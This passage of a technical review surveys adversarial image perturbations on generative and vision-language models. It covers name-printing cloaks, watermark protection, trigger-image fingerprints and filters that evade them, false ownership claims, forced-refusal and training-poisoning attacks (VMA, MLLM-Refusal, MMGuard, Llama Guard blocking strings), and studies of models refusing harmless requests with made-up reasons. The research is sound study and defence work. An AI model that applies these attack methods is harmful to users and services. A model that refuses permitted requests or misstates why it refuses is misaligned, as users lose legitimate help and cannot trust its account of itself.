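The method alters a painting so that its latent representation moves towards that of a black image with the artist's name in white letters. When a diffusion model reworks the altered painting, the name appears in the result. An earlier cloak called AdvDM only fills the output with chaotic textures, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a user might blame the model for these and not think of copyright.

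A separate search for every painting would be slow, so the method uses a neural network trained to produce the perturbation from a painting and a name. The training objective rewards a close match between the latent representations and penalises large changes to the painting. Changes under the letters count five times as heavily, because the name would otherwise show in the protected painting too. A second network is trained to tell altered paintings from originals, and the first is trained to make its changes harder for the second to detect. The trained network takes 0.2 seconds per picture, compared with more than 30 for the two earlier methods in the comparison.

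Zhu and colleagues measured the result by correlating the generated pictures with the image of the name, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

| Use of the protected picture | AdvDM | Mist | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworking one picture | 0 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Learning a new concept from four pictures | 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Mist, another earlier cloak, steers the model towards a target picture, and the researchers gave it the same names as targets. In the second row, a technique called textual inversion teaches the generator a new "word" for what a group of four pictures has in common. A name that appears in this row shows that someone used the pictures to teach a generator something. This is close to what a training-data mark does, although textual inversion leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

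The correlation can't serve as a detector, though, because the researchers calculated it by subtracting a picture generated from the unprotected original, and an artist who finds a suspicious picture online would not have that generated picture. They say they do not extract the watermark, so a person has to read the name, and they report no false-alarm rate. The name is not secret, and anyone can print "REMBRANDT" across a picture, so it works better as a warning to the imitator and the public than as proof of who owns the original.

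The name also gets fainter with less favourable settings. In the test on single pictures, the correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.21 after JPEG compression and to 0.16 after a smoothing method designed to remove perturbations. A smaller limit on the changes gave 0.13, and a larger one gave 0.41 but made the image considerably worse. Even at the default setting, the reported quality score implies a typical change of about 8 brightness levels per value, which is more than VMA's smallest limit allows for any single value. Zhu and colleagues computed the perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tried them on three other generators, but they give only example pictures for these. The name was weaker in those pictures, and it was not obvious in the output from Runway's tool.

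### Guarding a visible logo

Other work uses an ordinary visible logo as the watermark and a perturbation to keep thieves from erasing it. Some neural networks can remove a logo without any prior information about it. They usually predict a mask, a map of where the logo is, and then fill in the background.

*Watermark Vaccine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2022) computes perturbations that interfere with watermark-removal networks. The method perturbs the picture before anyone adds the logo, because websites often add logos automatically at the end of an upload and change them later. The same perturbation can then protect any logo.

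One version, the disrupting vaccine, makes the removal network's output as different from the original picture as possible, so removing the logo also ruins the picture.

The inerasable vaccine adjusts the logo-free picture until the network returns it unchanged and predicts an empty mask, which is correct for a picture without a logo. The perturbation still pushes the network towards an empty mask when a logo is present, so some or all of the logo stays.

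Liu and colleagues tested both vaccines on 10,000 combinations of pictures and logos with a budget of 8/255. The disrupting vaccine raised the average error in the output of a network called WDNet from 3.1 to 8.5 brightness levels, while random noise of the same size raised it only to 3.2. For the inerasable vaccine, they measured the difference between the network's output and the logo-bearing picture inside the logo area, where a smaller difference means more of the logo survived. It fell from 52.8 to 28.0 on WDNet, but only from 42.7 to 37.4 on another network, BVMR. This vaccine also helped less with large logos, which are the ones people notice.

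Neither vaccine transferred well to other networks. A disrupting vaccine made for WDNet left BVMR's error at 2.80, compared with 2.78 for an unprotected picture. Adding together vaccines for all three tested networks worked better against WDNet, but the protector has to know which networks to include. The three networks date from 2019 to 2021, and these results give little reason to expect protection against removal tools built since.

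The perturbation in this method carries no message. It protects the logo from removal tools, and the logo is the evidence of ownership.

### Combining a cloak with a trace

Some newer methods try to make the perturbation traceable. Zhang and colleagues list Traceable Adversarial Examples (2024), which turns a perturbation into copyright evidence that a verifier can check from the picture alone. ConceptWM, also from 2024, is meant to keep a mark readable after purification (processing that destroys perturbations) and after further training of the generator.

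*FeatMark* (2026), the most recent example, focuses on tracing. It trains a private decoder to recover a user-specific message from images an imitator has generated, without access to the imitator's model. On faces and paintings, the decoder is highly accurate on marked images and little better than chance on clean ones.

The Van Gogh test lacked this result on clean images, which is the starting point for estimating a false-alarm rate. Suppose a message has 32 bits and the reader has an independent 50% chance of getting each bit right on an unmarked picture. It would get at least 28 bits right on about one in 100,000 unmarked pictures, so an owner could set her threshold at 28. A trained reader may not behave like 32 independent coin flips, so she would still have to check the rate on a large number of unmarked pictures.

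*FeatMark* also argues for moving away from faint noise because most leading watermarks are low-amplitude signals, which an attacker can overwhelm with an equally faint adversarial perturbation. The same technique can therefore protect one image and remove the watermark from another.

Cloaking and tracing also conflict. If a cloak works perfectly, the imitator has nothing usable to publish, so there is no copy to trace. A trace is most useful when the imitation is good enough to circulate. A protector who wants both has to fit them into one small perturbation, and Zhang and colleagues write that almost nothing is known about how such signals interfere or how to divide the perturbation budget among them.

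None of this is close to routine use in 2026. In a table of 32 methods for tracing training data, models and media, Zhang and colleagues rate every one as tested only in the laboratory or on benchmarks. The table does not include Watermark Vaccine or the method that prints names.

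## Adversarial images that show who owns a model

A perturbed picture can also protect a model. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open vision-language model can fine-tune it (train it further on examples of a particular task) and sell access to the result. Some licences forbid this or require credit. If the seller claims to have built the model independently, the original developer can't inspect the weights to check, and can only send the service pictures and questions and read the answers.

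A trigger image is a picture perturbed so that one model and its fine-tuned descendants give a telltale answer to it. Let M be the published model, M′ a descendant, U an unrelated model, x the trigger image, q the question that goes with it and a the answer the developer chose. The trigger has to meet two requirements:

M(x, q) = M′(x, q) = a
U(x, q) ≠ a

The requirements conflict. A perturbation that exploits tiny details of M's weights will fail once fine-tuning changes them, and one that exploits something many models share will implicate developers who did not copy M.

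An older approach trains the model to memorise secret questions and answers before its release. Instructional Fingerprinting (IF) does this for language models. This training alters the model, and it does not help a developer whose weights are already public.

### PLA: optimising against a model that resists

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images*, introduced the Parameter Learning Attack (PLA), which needs no change to the published model. It works as follows:

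1. Start with an ordinary photograph and an unlikely question and answer, such as "Please stop." and "I'm playing games."
2. Compute the gradient of that answer's probability, both for the colour values and for the model's weights.
3. Adjust a copy of the weights slightly so that the answer becomes less likely.
4. Take one step of projected gradient descent on the picture towards the answer, with a step size of 1/255 and a budget of 16/255.
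5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times, then discard the altered copy.

Without step 3, this is ordinary projected gradient descent. Step 3 turns the search into a contest:

min over pictures, max over weights, of −log P(a | picture, q, weights)

Suppose picture A produces the answer with probability 0.99 on the published weights but 0.1 after a slight change to them, while the probabilities for picture B are 0.9 and 0.8. An ordinary search would select A, while PLA would select B, which is more likely to keep working after fine-tuning. PLA uses the altered copy to approximate the model's descendants, which the developer has never seen.

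The researchers made 1,000 triggers for LLaVA-1.5 by combining 200 photographs with five question-and-answer pairs. They then fine-tuned the model on six tasks: questions about everyday photographs, two sets of questions about text in pictures, descriptions of paintings, mathematics, and diagrams of molecules. They used full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights of the parts being trained, and LoRA, which trains small additional matrices. The table shows the average share of triggers that produced the chosen answer.

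| Method | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perturbation | 3% | 2% |
| Random changes to the weights during the search | 22% | 16% |
| IF | 21% | 11% |
| PLA | 55% | 52% |

PLA's lowest figure for any task was 36%, on mathematics. The choice of words also mattered. "Please stop." paired with "I'm playing games." worked 72% of the time after LoRA, but "Describe the image." paired with "I won't tell." worked only 40% of the time. Wang, Tang and colleagues think odd questions work better because the training data contains few examples of them.

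PLA also needs a larger perturbation than VMA does. On the molecule task, one set of triggers never worked at 4/255 or below, but worked 19% of the time at 8/255 and 58% at 16/255. Increasing the perturbation further helped little.

To check for false matches, the researchers gave the triggers to five other models, including Qwen2-VL, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-NeXT. None gave any of the chosen answers. LLaVA-NeXT is the most informative of these because it is the successor to LLaVA-1.5 and comes from the same developers.

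### AGDI: adding the meaning of the answer

Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Ownership*, argue that PLA's triggers still depend too much on how the base model happens to respond. Their method, adversarial-guided dual injection (AGDI), keeps PLA's contest and adds a second objective, which moves the picture's embedding, computed by the model's CLIP-like image encoder, towards the embedding of the chosen answer's text. A trigger for "I'm playing games." should then make the model produce those words and also have an embedding closer to theirs.

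The method uses the encoder because fine-tuning usually changes it little. Xia and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the average similarity between triggers and their target texts by 0.5% to 9.3%.

With the encoder objective but not the objective for the exact words, the triggers worked at most 4% of the time. With both objectives, AGDI beat the researchers' re-run of PLA on every task, by 12 to 24 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 and by 3 to 9 on Qwen2-VL. It also produced no false matches on four unrelated models, including LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT).

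However, the re-run results differ a lot from the original PLA results. The table gives averages for LLaVA-1.5 after LoRA fine-tuning, over the five tasks that both papers used.

| Method | Reported by Wang, Tang and colleagues | Reported by Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perturbation | 2.8% | 20.4% |
| Random changes to the weights | 24.4% | 20.4% |
| PLA | 53.4% | 37.6% |
| AGDI | not tested | 53.0% |

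AGDI's average is thus about the same as the one PLA originally achieved. Both groups used the same five question-and-answer pairs, the same budget and the same number of rounds, so the gap between PLA's two scores probably comes from details of the fine-tuning or the implementation. AGDI may well be better than PLA, but PLA's score differed between the two laboratories by as much as the new objective improved it. A developer who expects either paper's match rate in a dispute could be far off.

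### SIF: hiding the signal in an ordinary answer

PLA and AGDI triggers both produce answers unrelated to the picture. If a customer asks for a description of a skier and gets "CVPR conference" in reply, the seller may realise that the customer is running a test. In *SIF*, Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026) built a filter on this idea. The seller runs a small unrelated model alongside the stolen one and returns the small model's answer whenever the two models' answers differ greatly. With this filter, PLA's match rate was 7% on LLaVA-1.5 and 11% on Qwen2.5-VL. Zhao and colleagues did not test AGDI, but its answers are the same odd phrases, so the filter would probably catch them too.

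SIF, short for Semantically In-Distribution Fingerprints, uses ordinary pictures and questions and gets sensible answers. The evidence is in the choice of words. It borrows a technique for marking machine-written text, in which a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. A program that controls the model can raise the scores of green tokens slightly as the model writes, and a detector with the key counts them. An unmarked text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones. The detector calculates

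z = (green tokens − T/2) / √(T/4)

An answer of 100 tokens with 65 green ones gives z = 3. If the tokens were independent, about one in 740 unmarked answers would score that high.

The developer doesn't control how a stolen copy of the model chooses its tokens, so SIF perturbs an image to make the model favour green tokens. First, the model describes the original image while a program biases its choices towards green tokens. SIF then perturbs the image until the model, now running without the program, tends to produce the same description and to choose green tokens. To help the signal survive fine-tuning, each round of the search finds the small shift in the model's internal activations that would weaken the signal most, then improves the image with that shift applied. PLA alters a copy of the weights for the same purpose.

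With the filter running, SIF's match rate was 86% on LLaVA-1.5 and 85% on Qwen2.5-VL. GPT-4.1 judged that 86% of PLA's interactions looked like ownership tests, compared with 4% of SIF's.

Zhao and colleagues also tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published, which is closer to a real dispute than testing models they had fine-tuned themselves.

| Base model | Fine-tuned on | PLA | SIF |
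|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | General instructions (LlavaMix) | 0% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Turning diagrams into code (TikZ) | 13% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Four tasks, by the researchers (average) | 35% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Using graphical interfaces (GUI-Actor) | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Four tasks, by the researchers (average) | 38% | 52% |

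On LLaVA-1.5, both methods did worse on other people's models than on the researchers' own. PLA failed completely on LlavaMix, so using more of its triggers would not have exposed that model.

The SIF percentages depend on the threshold for a match, and the way the method sets that threshold is a weak point. For each trigger, Zhao and colleagues use the highest score of any model in a group of unrelated models. They write that this guarantees zero false positives, but it does so only for the models in that group. If the group has four models, a fifth unrelated model that behaves much like them will have the highest score on about one trigger in five. That gives it a match rate of around 20%, which is uncomfortably close to the 31% on LlavaMix. SIF had no matches on the unrelated models in its reliability test, but the paper doesn't list the models that set the thresholds, so the two groups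 may overlap.

SIF is also fragile to image processing. Mild JPEG compression cut its match rate on LLaVA-1.5 to 18%, and resizing cut it to 23%. PLA's match rate was zero in both cases.

### What would persuade a sceptical judge

A judge who has the developer's triggers and access to the seller's service has to decide how many triggers to send, how many matches to require, and which independently trained models to use for comparison.

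The number of triggers matters more than a high match rate. In the SIF experiments, PLA produced one false match in 200 attempts on LLaVA-1.5-13B, a larger version of the model used to make the triggers. To be cautious, the judge could assume that an innocent model matches 2% of the time, four times that rate. If she sends 20 triggers and requires 5 matches, she will wrongly flag an innocent model about once in 26,000 tests. A descendant that matches half the time will almost always be caught, but one that matches 13% of the time, as the TikZ model did with PLA's triggers, will be caught only 11% of the time. If she sends 100 triggers and requires 10 matches, the false alarm rate is about the same, one in 29,000, but the chance of catching the 13% descendant rises to 85%. SIF takes about six minutes to compute a trigger on one high-end graphics processor, so 100 would take about ten hours.

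These calculations assume that the triggers succeed or fail independently. They won't if hundreds of them share five answers, because a model that habitually says "I won't tell." would match every trigger that expects that answer. The judge should therefore require triggers with many different expected answers. She should also send each original, unperturbed photograph with the same question. If the model still gives the expected answer, that trigger is not evidence of ownership.

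The comparison models are the weakest part of the published evidence. PLA's check used five and AGDI's used four. If none of five innocent models fails the test, the judge can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of innocent models would fail it. Lowering that figure below 5% would require 59 models without a failure. This calculation is harsh because it ignores the scores themselves, which were all near zero and far from failing. But a seller's lawyer would point out that the next model might share more with the developer's than any of the five did. The most useful comparisons are models that other groups trained separately from the same image encoder and language model.

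### False claims

Even a perfect match shows only that two models are related, not which came first or who made either. Anyone who downloads the published weights can run PLA on them, produce working triggers and claim to be the owner. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to every fingerprint that someone can extract from a finished model.

The usual remedy is a commitment. The developer computes a short code from the weights, the triggers and any secret key, and publishes it with a trusted date. The code reveals nothing about these inputs, but she can't later swap them for others. According to *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), a paper on fingerprints for language models, the judge should check, before sending any queries, that the date is earlier than the disputed deployment. The commitment also stops honest owners from searching afterwards for a key that happens to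 fit someone else's model. With SIF, for example, an owner who tried a thousand keys on one unmarked answer could expect the best key to score above 3.

Commitments take away part of the appeal of trigger images. PLA's main appeal is that developers can use it after releasing a model, but a rival can download the model on the day of its release and register triggers an hour later. A developer who wants her registration date to settle a dispute therefore has to register before publishing, and she needs somewhere to register. *FIT-Print* (2025) proposes fingerprints meant to resist false claims, but acknowledges that the trustworthy registry they depend on did not yet exist.

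A date doesn't stop every false claim, because a dishonest accuser can prepare one before the victim's model exists. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how. The accuser trains a model on similar data, computes adversarial images that fool it and several others, and registers them as triggers. Because adversarial examples transfer between models, models that other people train later give the same wrong answers. The researchers tested this on image classifiers with perturbation budgets of 16/255, and their false claims succeeded against all six ownership schemes at realistic thresholds. Without any knowledge of its internals, they also got Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, to give the accuser's chosen answers to about 68% of the triggers. That is above the thresholds for the five schemes that count matches, which ranged from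 3% to 56%.

Rekognition had only two possible answers in that test, which made matches easy. Trigger images for vision-language models are harder to fake in this way because exact wording transfers poorly between models. That poor transfer is a problem for the photographer, but it protects an innocent developer as long as the judge insists on exact and arbitrary wording. Wang, Tang and colleagues also accept answers that mean the same as the target. If the standard is loose enough, an accuser could choose an answer such as "a dog" and produce it with one of the newer attacks that make many commercial models misdescribe a picture.

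Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge also train independent models and reject any triggers that work on them. She would have to limit how often accusers can bring cases, or they could learn to get around her models. She could also compute the triggers herself from the weights the accuser submits, which would prevent the accuser from planting doctored triggers but wouldn't show that the accuser owns the weights. Xiong and colleagues give a registration authority control of the secret key and let only the judge send the test inputs. Their method requires the owner to train the fingerprint into a language model, so it can't help with weights that are already public.

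Ordinary records may settle more disputes than any of these methods. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) acknowledges that someone could use its method to claim a model they do not own, and says that courts would typically also want records of training data, compute logs or electricity bills. Zhao and colleagues likewise present SIF as a first screening step, not as legal proof. Screening is the right role for trigger images at present, since a developer can use them to decide which of many services to investigate, and then ask for documents. She also has to show that the seller broke the licence, because many licences allow fine-tuning.

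### A weakness that descendants inherit

Companies that fine-tune a public model often overestimate the protection they get from keeping their own weights secret. An attacker can compute perturbations on the public base model and try them on the company's service. PLA and AGDI show how to make such perturbations keep working after fine-tuning. To turn these methods into an attack, someone would only have to replace the developer's chosen answer with a harmful one.

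Both papers include a question and answer pair that is already close to an attack. A picture that makes a model reply "I won't tell." to "Describe the image." stops the model from doing its job. PLA's version worked on 40% of attempts after fine-tuning, and AGDI's worked on 37%, 48% and 62% of attempts on three descendants of LLaVA-1.5. These figures assume that the attacker knows the question, which is realistic if an application sends the same instruction with every upload, as a moderation tool might, but not if users type their own questions into a chatbot.

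It is less clear how much PLA and AGDI add to what attackers could already do. Two of the three groups found that ordinary perturbations rarely survived fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5, with success rates of 8% or less, while Xia and colleagues found rates of 11% to 31%. On descendants of Qwen2-VL fine-tuned for medicine, driving, finance, satellite images and science, ordinary perturbations worked 41% to 69% of the time, compared with 58% to 88% for AGDI. For that model family, a company can't count on fine-tuning to protect it even from ordinary perturbations.

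The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called TRAP, which identifies a model by using the strings of text that attackers use to get around a chatbot's safety training.

An owner needs enough matches to rule out chance, whereas an attacker who can upload many pictures may need only one to work. If the developer of an open model trains it to withstand perturbations before publishing it, models derived from it will probably be safer, but she will find it harder to make triggers that identify them.

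## Making a model refuse: attack on a service or protection of a picture

A refusal attack is a perturbation that makes a model decline a legitimate request. Wang and colleagues call this use of VMA denial of service, the security term for stopping people from using a system. The term also covers sponge examples, which make a model run far longer than usual and tie up hardware that other customers need. A refusal attack has nearly the opposite effect, because a refusal usually ends within a sentence or two and tends to use less computing time than a proper answer. It affects only the person who asked, and requests with other pictures go through as normal. An operator who monitors only the load on its machines could therefore catch sponge examples and miss refusal attacks.

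Attackers can also force refusals with text. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang and Xiong (2024) computed harmless-looking strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests for harmful content, block over 97% of user requests. The attacker needs the screening model's weights and a way to insert the string into other people's prompts. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes a "blocker" document that, once added to the database a chatbot consults, stops the chatbot from answering a particular question. An attacker who uses a perturbed picture doesn't need access to the victim's prompts or the database, because the victim may find the picture online and upload it herself.

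### VMA's refusal test

Wang and colleagues' refusal test uses 161 image-question pairs from MM-Vet, a benchmark for vision-language models. The table shows how often each model refused at each budget.

| Budget | LLaVA | Qwen2-VL | Phi3 | DeepSeek-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.62% | 0% | 0.62% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 93.79% | 94.41% | 96.89% | 88.20% |
| 8/255 | 99.38% | 94.41% | 100% | 97.52% |
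| 16/255 | 98.76% | 99.38% | 100% | 97.52% |

Every figure corresponds to a whole number of pairs, which was not true of the Van Gogh test. For example, the lowest rate at 4/255, 88.20%, is 142 refusals out of 161. Like VMA's other results, these rates apply to an attacker who has the model and knows the question.

In the published examples, every refusal opens with "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide", followed by a made-up reason. One question was about the sum 9 + 3 at the bottom left of an arithmetic worksheet. Phi3 replied that answering equations "goes against responsible AI practices", while Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL replied that the sum was not visible in the image. A user will probably blame the model's rules or the photograph and won't suspect that someone tampered with the file.

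Models also refuse harmless requests when nobody has attacked them, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of an attack. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a plain white image to each of 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% on GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With neutral requests, the white image raised the rate by at most 2 percentage points on three of the four models. To show that a perturbation caused a refusal, an investigator therefore has to send the original picture with the same question and compare the replies.

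### Forced refusal as privacy protection

*Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses forced refusals to protect privacy. Its method, ImageProtector, is meant to stop anyone who bulk-downloads personal pictures posted online from using an open vision-language model to extract names, locations and other private details. The paper concentrates on open models because commercial services usually limit request rates and are more likely to notice bulk use. This focus also makes its white-box assumption realistic, since the owner of a picture can download the same models as the snooper.

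The owner doesn't know what the snooper will ask, so she optimises against a set of guesses called shadow questions. For a picture x and a refusal sentence R, ImageProtector looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that maximises

the average of P(R | x + δ, q) over all chosen models and all shadow questions q

With one model and one question, this is VMA's objective.

In practice, the program minimises the average of −log P instead. Shao and colleagues introduce this as a smoother form of the same objective, but with several questions the two forms can favour different pictures. Suppose picture A makes a model refuse three shadow questions with probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, while picture B gives 0.6 for each. A has the higher average probability, 0.66 against 0.60. But the average of −log P is 1.54 for A and 0.51 for B, so minimising it favours B. This suits the owner, who does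 not want the model to answer even one question.

For each picture, the program picks one of ten stock refusals at random. The search uses projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 and a few randomly chosen shadow questions in each round.

The researchers tested six open models on 100 image and question pairs from each of four datasets. VQAv2 and GQA have questions about everyday photographs, and TextVQA has questions about text in pictures. CelebA has celebrity portraits, and GPT-4 wrote personal questions about them, such as "Where does this person live?" GPT-4 also judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows refusal rates, averaged over the four datasets, for three kinds of shadow question: the exact question the snooper asks, ten rewordings of a similar question, and fifty general questions that could be asked about any picture.

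| Model | Exact | Similar | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| InstructBLIP | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 100% | 89% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 98% | 92% | 82% |
| Average | 95% | 91% | 86% |

The last column applies to the photographer, who cannot predict the question. The two newest models, Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL, almost always refused when the program had the exact question, but did so 16 or 17 percentage points less often when it had only general questions.

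The shadow questions make a large difference. When the researchers adapted an older attack that uses none, LLaVA-1.5 refused only 2% of the time. With general shadow questions, ImageProtector also made the six models refuse 84% of general-knowledge questions unrelated to the attached picture. VMA's perturbations mostly failed on unrelated questions in the *Attention Hijacking* tests, although those tests used a different method and different target outputs.

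The refusal rate may understate how well a perturbation protects privacy. On VQAv2, LLaVA-1.5 answered 92% of questions correctly without a perturbation. With one, it refused about 88% and answered about 3% correctly, so most of the replies that weren't refusals were wrong. A snooper would learn little from those replies but might be misled about the person in the picture.

Refusal rates were highest on the CelebA portraits for most models, and Shao and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models to treat faces as sensitive. If so, some models may decline to say where a stranger lives even without a perturbation. The paper gives a refusal rate for unperturbed pictures only for LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2, where it was zero, so readers cannot tell how many of the CelebA refusals ImageProtector caused.

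A snooper could use any of several open models, so the owner needs one perturbation that works on all of them. Optimising for LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat together gave refusal rates of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80. The researchers used only ten image and question pairs to save computing time, and eight refusals out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. The joint test excluded the newer Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL because they needed incompatible software.

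Protecting a picture is also slow. With general shadow questions, the search took 45.6 minutes per picture on one graphics processor for LLaVA-1.5 alone. At that speed, a photographer with 500 portraits would need about 16 days. The tests used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than the portraits people usually post. A snooper can also repeat the same question within a conversation, which in the tests lowered the refusal rate for general shadow questions from 88% to about 70%. Adding noise to the picture or purifying it weakened the protection further, but also made the model somewhat less accurate.

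### The same objective in an attack paper

Two years before ImageProtector, the same four researchers published its objective as an attack. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the method MLLM-Refusal. In its scenario, a company that sells a vision-language model perturbs pictures and posts them on social media. Customers of rival models who happen to use these pictures get refusals and become frustrated, and the company hopes to win them over.

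| | VMA's refusal test | MLLM-Refusal | ImageProtector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search maximises | Probability of a refusal from one model to one question | Average probability over several models and shadow questions | The same average |
| Main budget | 4/255 to 16/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Who perturbs the picture | An attacker | A rival company | The picture's owner |
| Who gets the refusal | A legitimate user | The target model's customers | A snooper, or anyone else who asks |
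| Effect of poor transfer | Limits the attack | Spares the company's own model | Leaves the picture readable by other models |

The last row shows why the attack's results can't simply be taken as evidence that the protection works. MLLM-Refusal caused almost no refusals in models left out of the optimisation. The 2024 paper counts this as a success because the company wants its own model to answer normally and look better than its rivals. For the photographer, it means a snooper can switch to a model she didn't include.

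Both papers also generate their general shadow questions by prompting GPT-4 to imagine a chatbot user who uploads an image, and then to write questions that this user might ask. The questions include "What is happening in this image?" and "What is the text in this image?" The 2026 paper calls them probing questions, but they are questions that ordinary customers ask. ImageProtector therefore trains its perturbations to block ordinary use as well as snooping.

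### Spoiling a picture for training

A refusal doesn't stop someone from using the picture to train a model. *To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MMGuard, which is meant to make unauthorised fine-tuning fail. It is designed for the case where a company scrapes pictures with questions and answers and fine-tunes an open model on them.

Suppose one scraped item is a photograph of a heron with the question "Which bird is this?" and the answer "A heron". MMGuard adds a perturbation to the photograph and a trigger of a few extra words to the question, choosing both so that a model in training can very easily predict the answer from them. The company's model then learns to associate the perturbation and trigger with the answer and learns less about herons. Later, given a clean photograph and a question without the trigger, it does worse than it would have after normal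 training.

The program finds the perturbation by alternating between briefly training a copy of the model on the protected data and adjusting the pictures and triggers to reduce that copy's errors further. PLA, the method for making trigger images, also altered a copy of the weights, but to make the chosen answer less likely, whereas here the training and the perturbation both reduce the error. A further term steers the model's attention towards the trigger and the most heavily perturbed parts of the image while the model writes the answer. Consistent with this explanation, the training error on protected data often fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its level on clean data, while accuracy on clean test pictures dropped.

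When the researchers knew which model the company would train, the protection often removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. On five models that played no part in the optimisation, accuracy was mostly only 2 to 8 percentage points lower than after clean fine-tuning. A loss of that size matters more when fine-tuning would have helped less. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, clean fine-tuning raised InternVL3.5's accuracy from 54.9% to 60.8%, and protected data left it at 54.9%. On TextVQA, clean fine-tuning raised Gemma 3's accuracy from 54.5% to 83.0%, and protected data still raised it to 75.5%, so the company would have kept about three-quarters of the gain.

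A refusal perturbation works only while a model is processing the file. But MMGuard acts during training, and its effect remains in the model's weights and changes answers about other people's clean pictures. It isn't designed to stop anyone from asking an existing model what the heron photograph shows. An owner can test a refusal perturbation on an open model in minutes, but she will probably never see how MMGuard affected a company's private model.

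MMGuard suits the owner of a whole dataset better than an individual photographer, whose pictures would make up a tiny part of most training sets. It also makes the protected items worse for human readers. Three human experts and three language models rated the items on a scale from 1 to 3. The average score fell from 2.86 to about 2 for how natural the text looked, and from 2.73 to 2.33 for how easily a person could answer the question.

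### Who consents, and who bears the cost

Shao and colleagues describe ImageProtector as something people can "opt in" to for images they own. Ownership is a good reason to let someone alter a picture, but it doesn't address the effect on other people who depend on a model to read it.

A blind person who follows the photographer online might ask an app what her latest portrait shows. She consented to the perturbation, but he didn't, and he loses the description if the model refuses. The model can't distinguish him from a snooper, because both may type the same question. For now he will often be unaffected, since ImageProtector doesn't cover closed commercial models, but he may well lose access if he runs an open model at home to keep his data private. The photographer can reduce the harm by writing a description for screen readers, choosing what to disclose. She could also try a perturbation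 optimized to make the model refuse questions about identity and answer the rest normally. ImageProtector's objective has no term for normal answers, so whether this would work is an open question.

A refusal perturbation can also keep a moderator's model from assessing an abusive picture. The uploader chose the perturbation and may have taken the picture, but the person it degrades agreed to neither. The harm depends on how the platform handles refusals. If its software treats "I can't assist with that request" as a sign that it found no violation, the picture stays up and the victim is harmed further. If it sends every refusal to a human reviewer, the platform pays for the extra work, and the reviewer has to look at the picture. The second policy is clearly better, and it also covers refusals that no attacker caused.

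When a journalist uses a model to check evidence, whether a perturbation that makes the model refuse is an attack or a protection depends on whose picture it is. Suppose an army unit posts perturbed photographs of a village, and she wants to search thousands of them for damaged buildings. The unit consents to the perturbation, but the slower investigation harms the villagers and the public. If she is instead trying to find a private person's home from holiday photographs, that person has a strong claim to protection. In both cases the perturbation is equally faint, and she can still examine the pictures herself. It only makes bulk analysis harder, which is what ImageProtector is designed to do.

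A seller who perturbs photographs he took of his own phone to hide a crack fully meets the ownership condition. A buyer then asks a shopping assistant whether the screen is damaged and gets a refusal, perhaps with the excuse that the image is blurred. This harms the buyer, the person the seller wants to persuade with the photographs. Someone who posts a portrait, by contrast, isn't asking anyone to pay for something based on it. Once an owner offers a picture as evidence in a sale, an insurance claim or an application, the other party has a reasonable claim to examine it with the tools they normally use.

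A third party who perturbs someone else's picture has the weakest case. If a stranger reposts an altered copy of the photographer's portrait, neither the photographer nor the people who get the refusals have consented, and she may be blamed for the refusals. Even a platform that perturbed every upload to protect its members' privacy would be making the choice for members who want their pictures described, and for their blind followers. Consent from the picture's owner isn't enough either, because the company in the MLLM-Refusal scenario would still be attacking its rivals' customers even if it used only photographs it took itself.

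An open notice would help to separate these cases. Shao and colleagues point out that any text could replace the refusal in their objective, so an owner could choose "The owner of this picture has asked AI systems not to describe it." A blind follower would then know whom to ask, and a journalist would know to look at the photographs herself. The seller could hardly use such a message without making the buyer suspicious. ImageProtector instead varies its stock refusals partly for stealth, a goal that makes more sense for the company attacking its rivals. But an unusual sentence would probably be harder to force from the model than a stock refusal, and it would show a snooper which of the photographer's pictures to purify before trying again.

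## Privacy: forced statements, real leaks and protective noise

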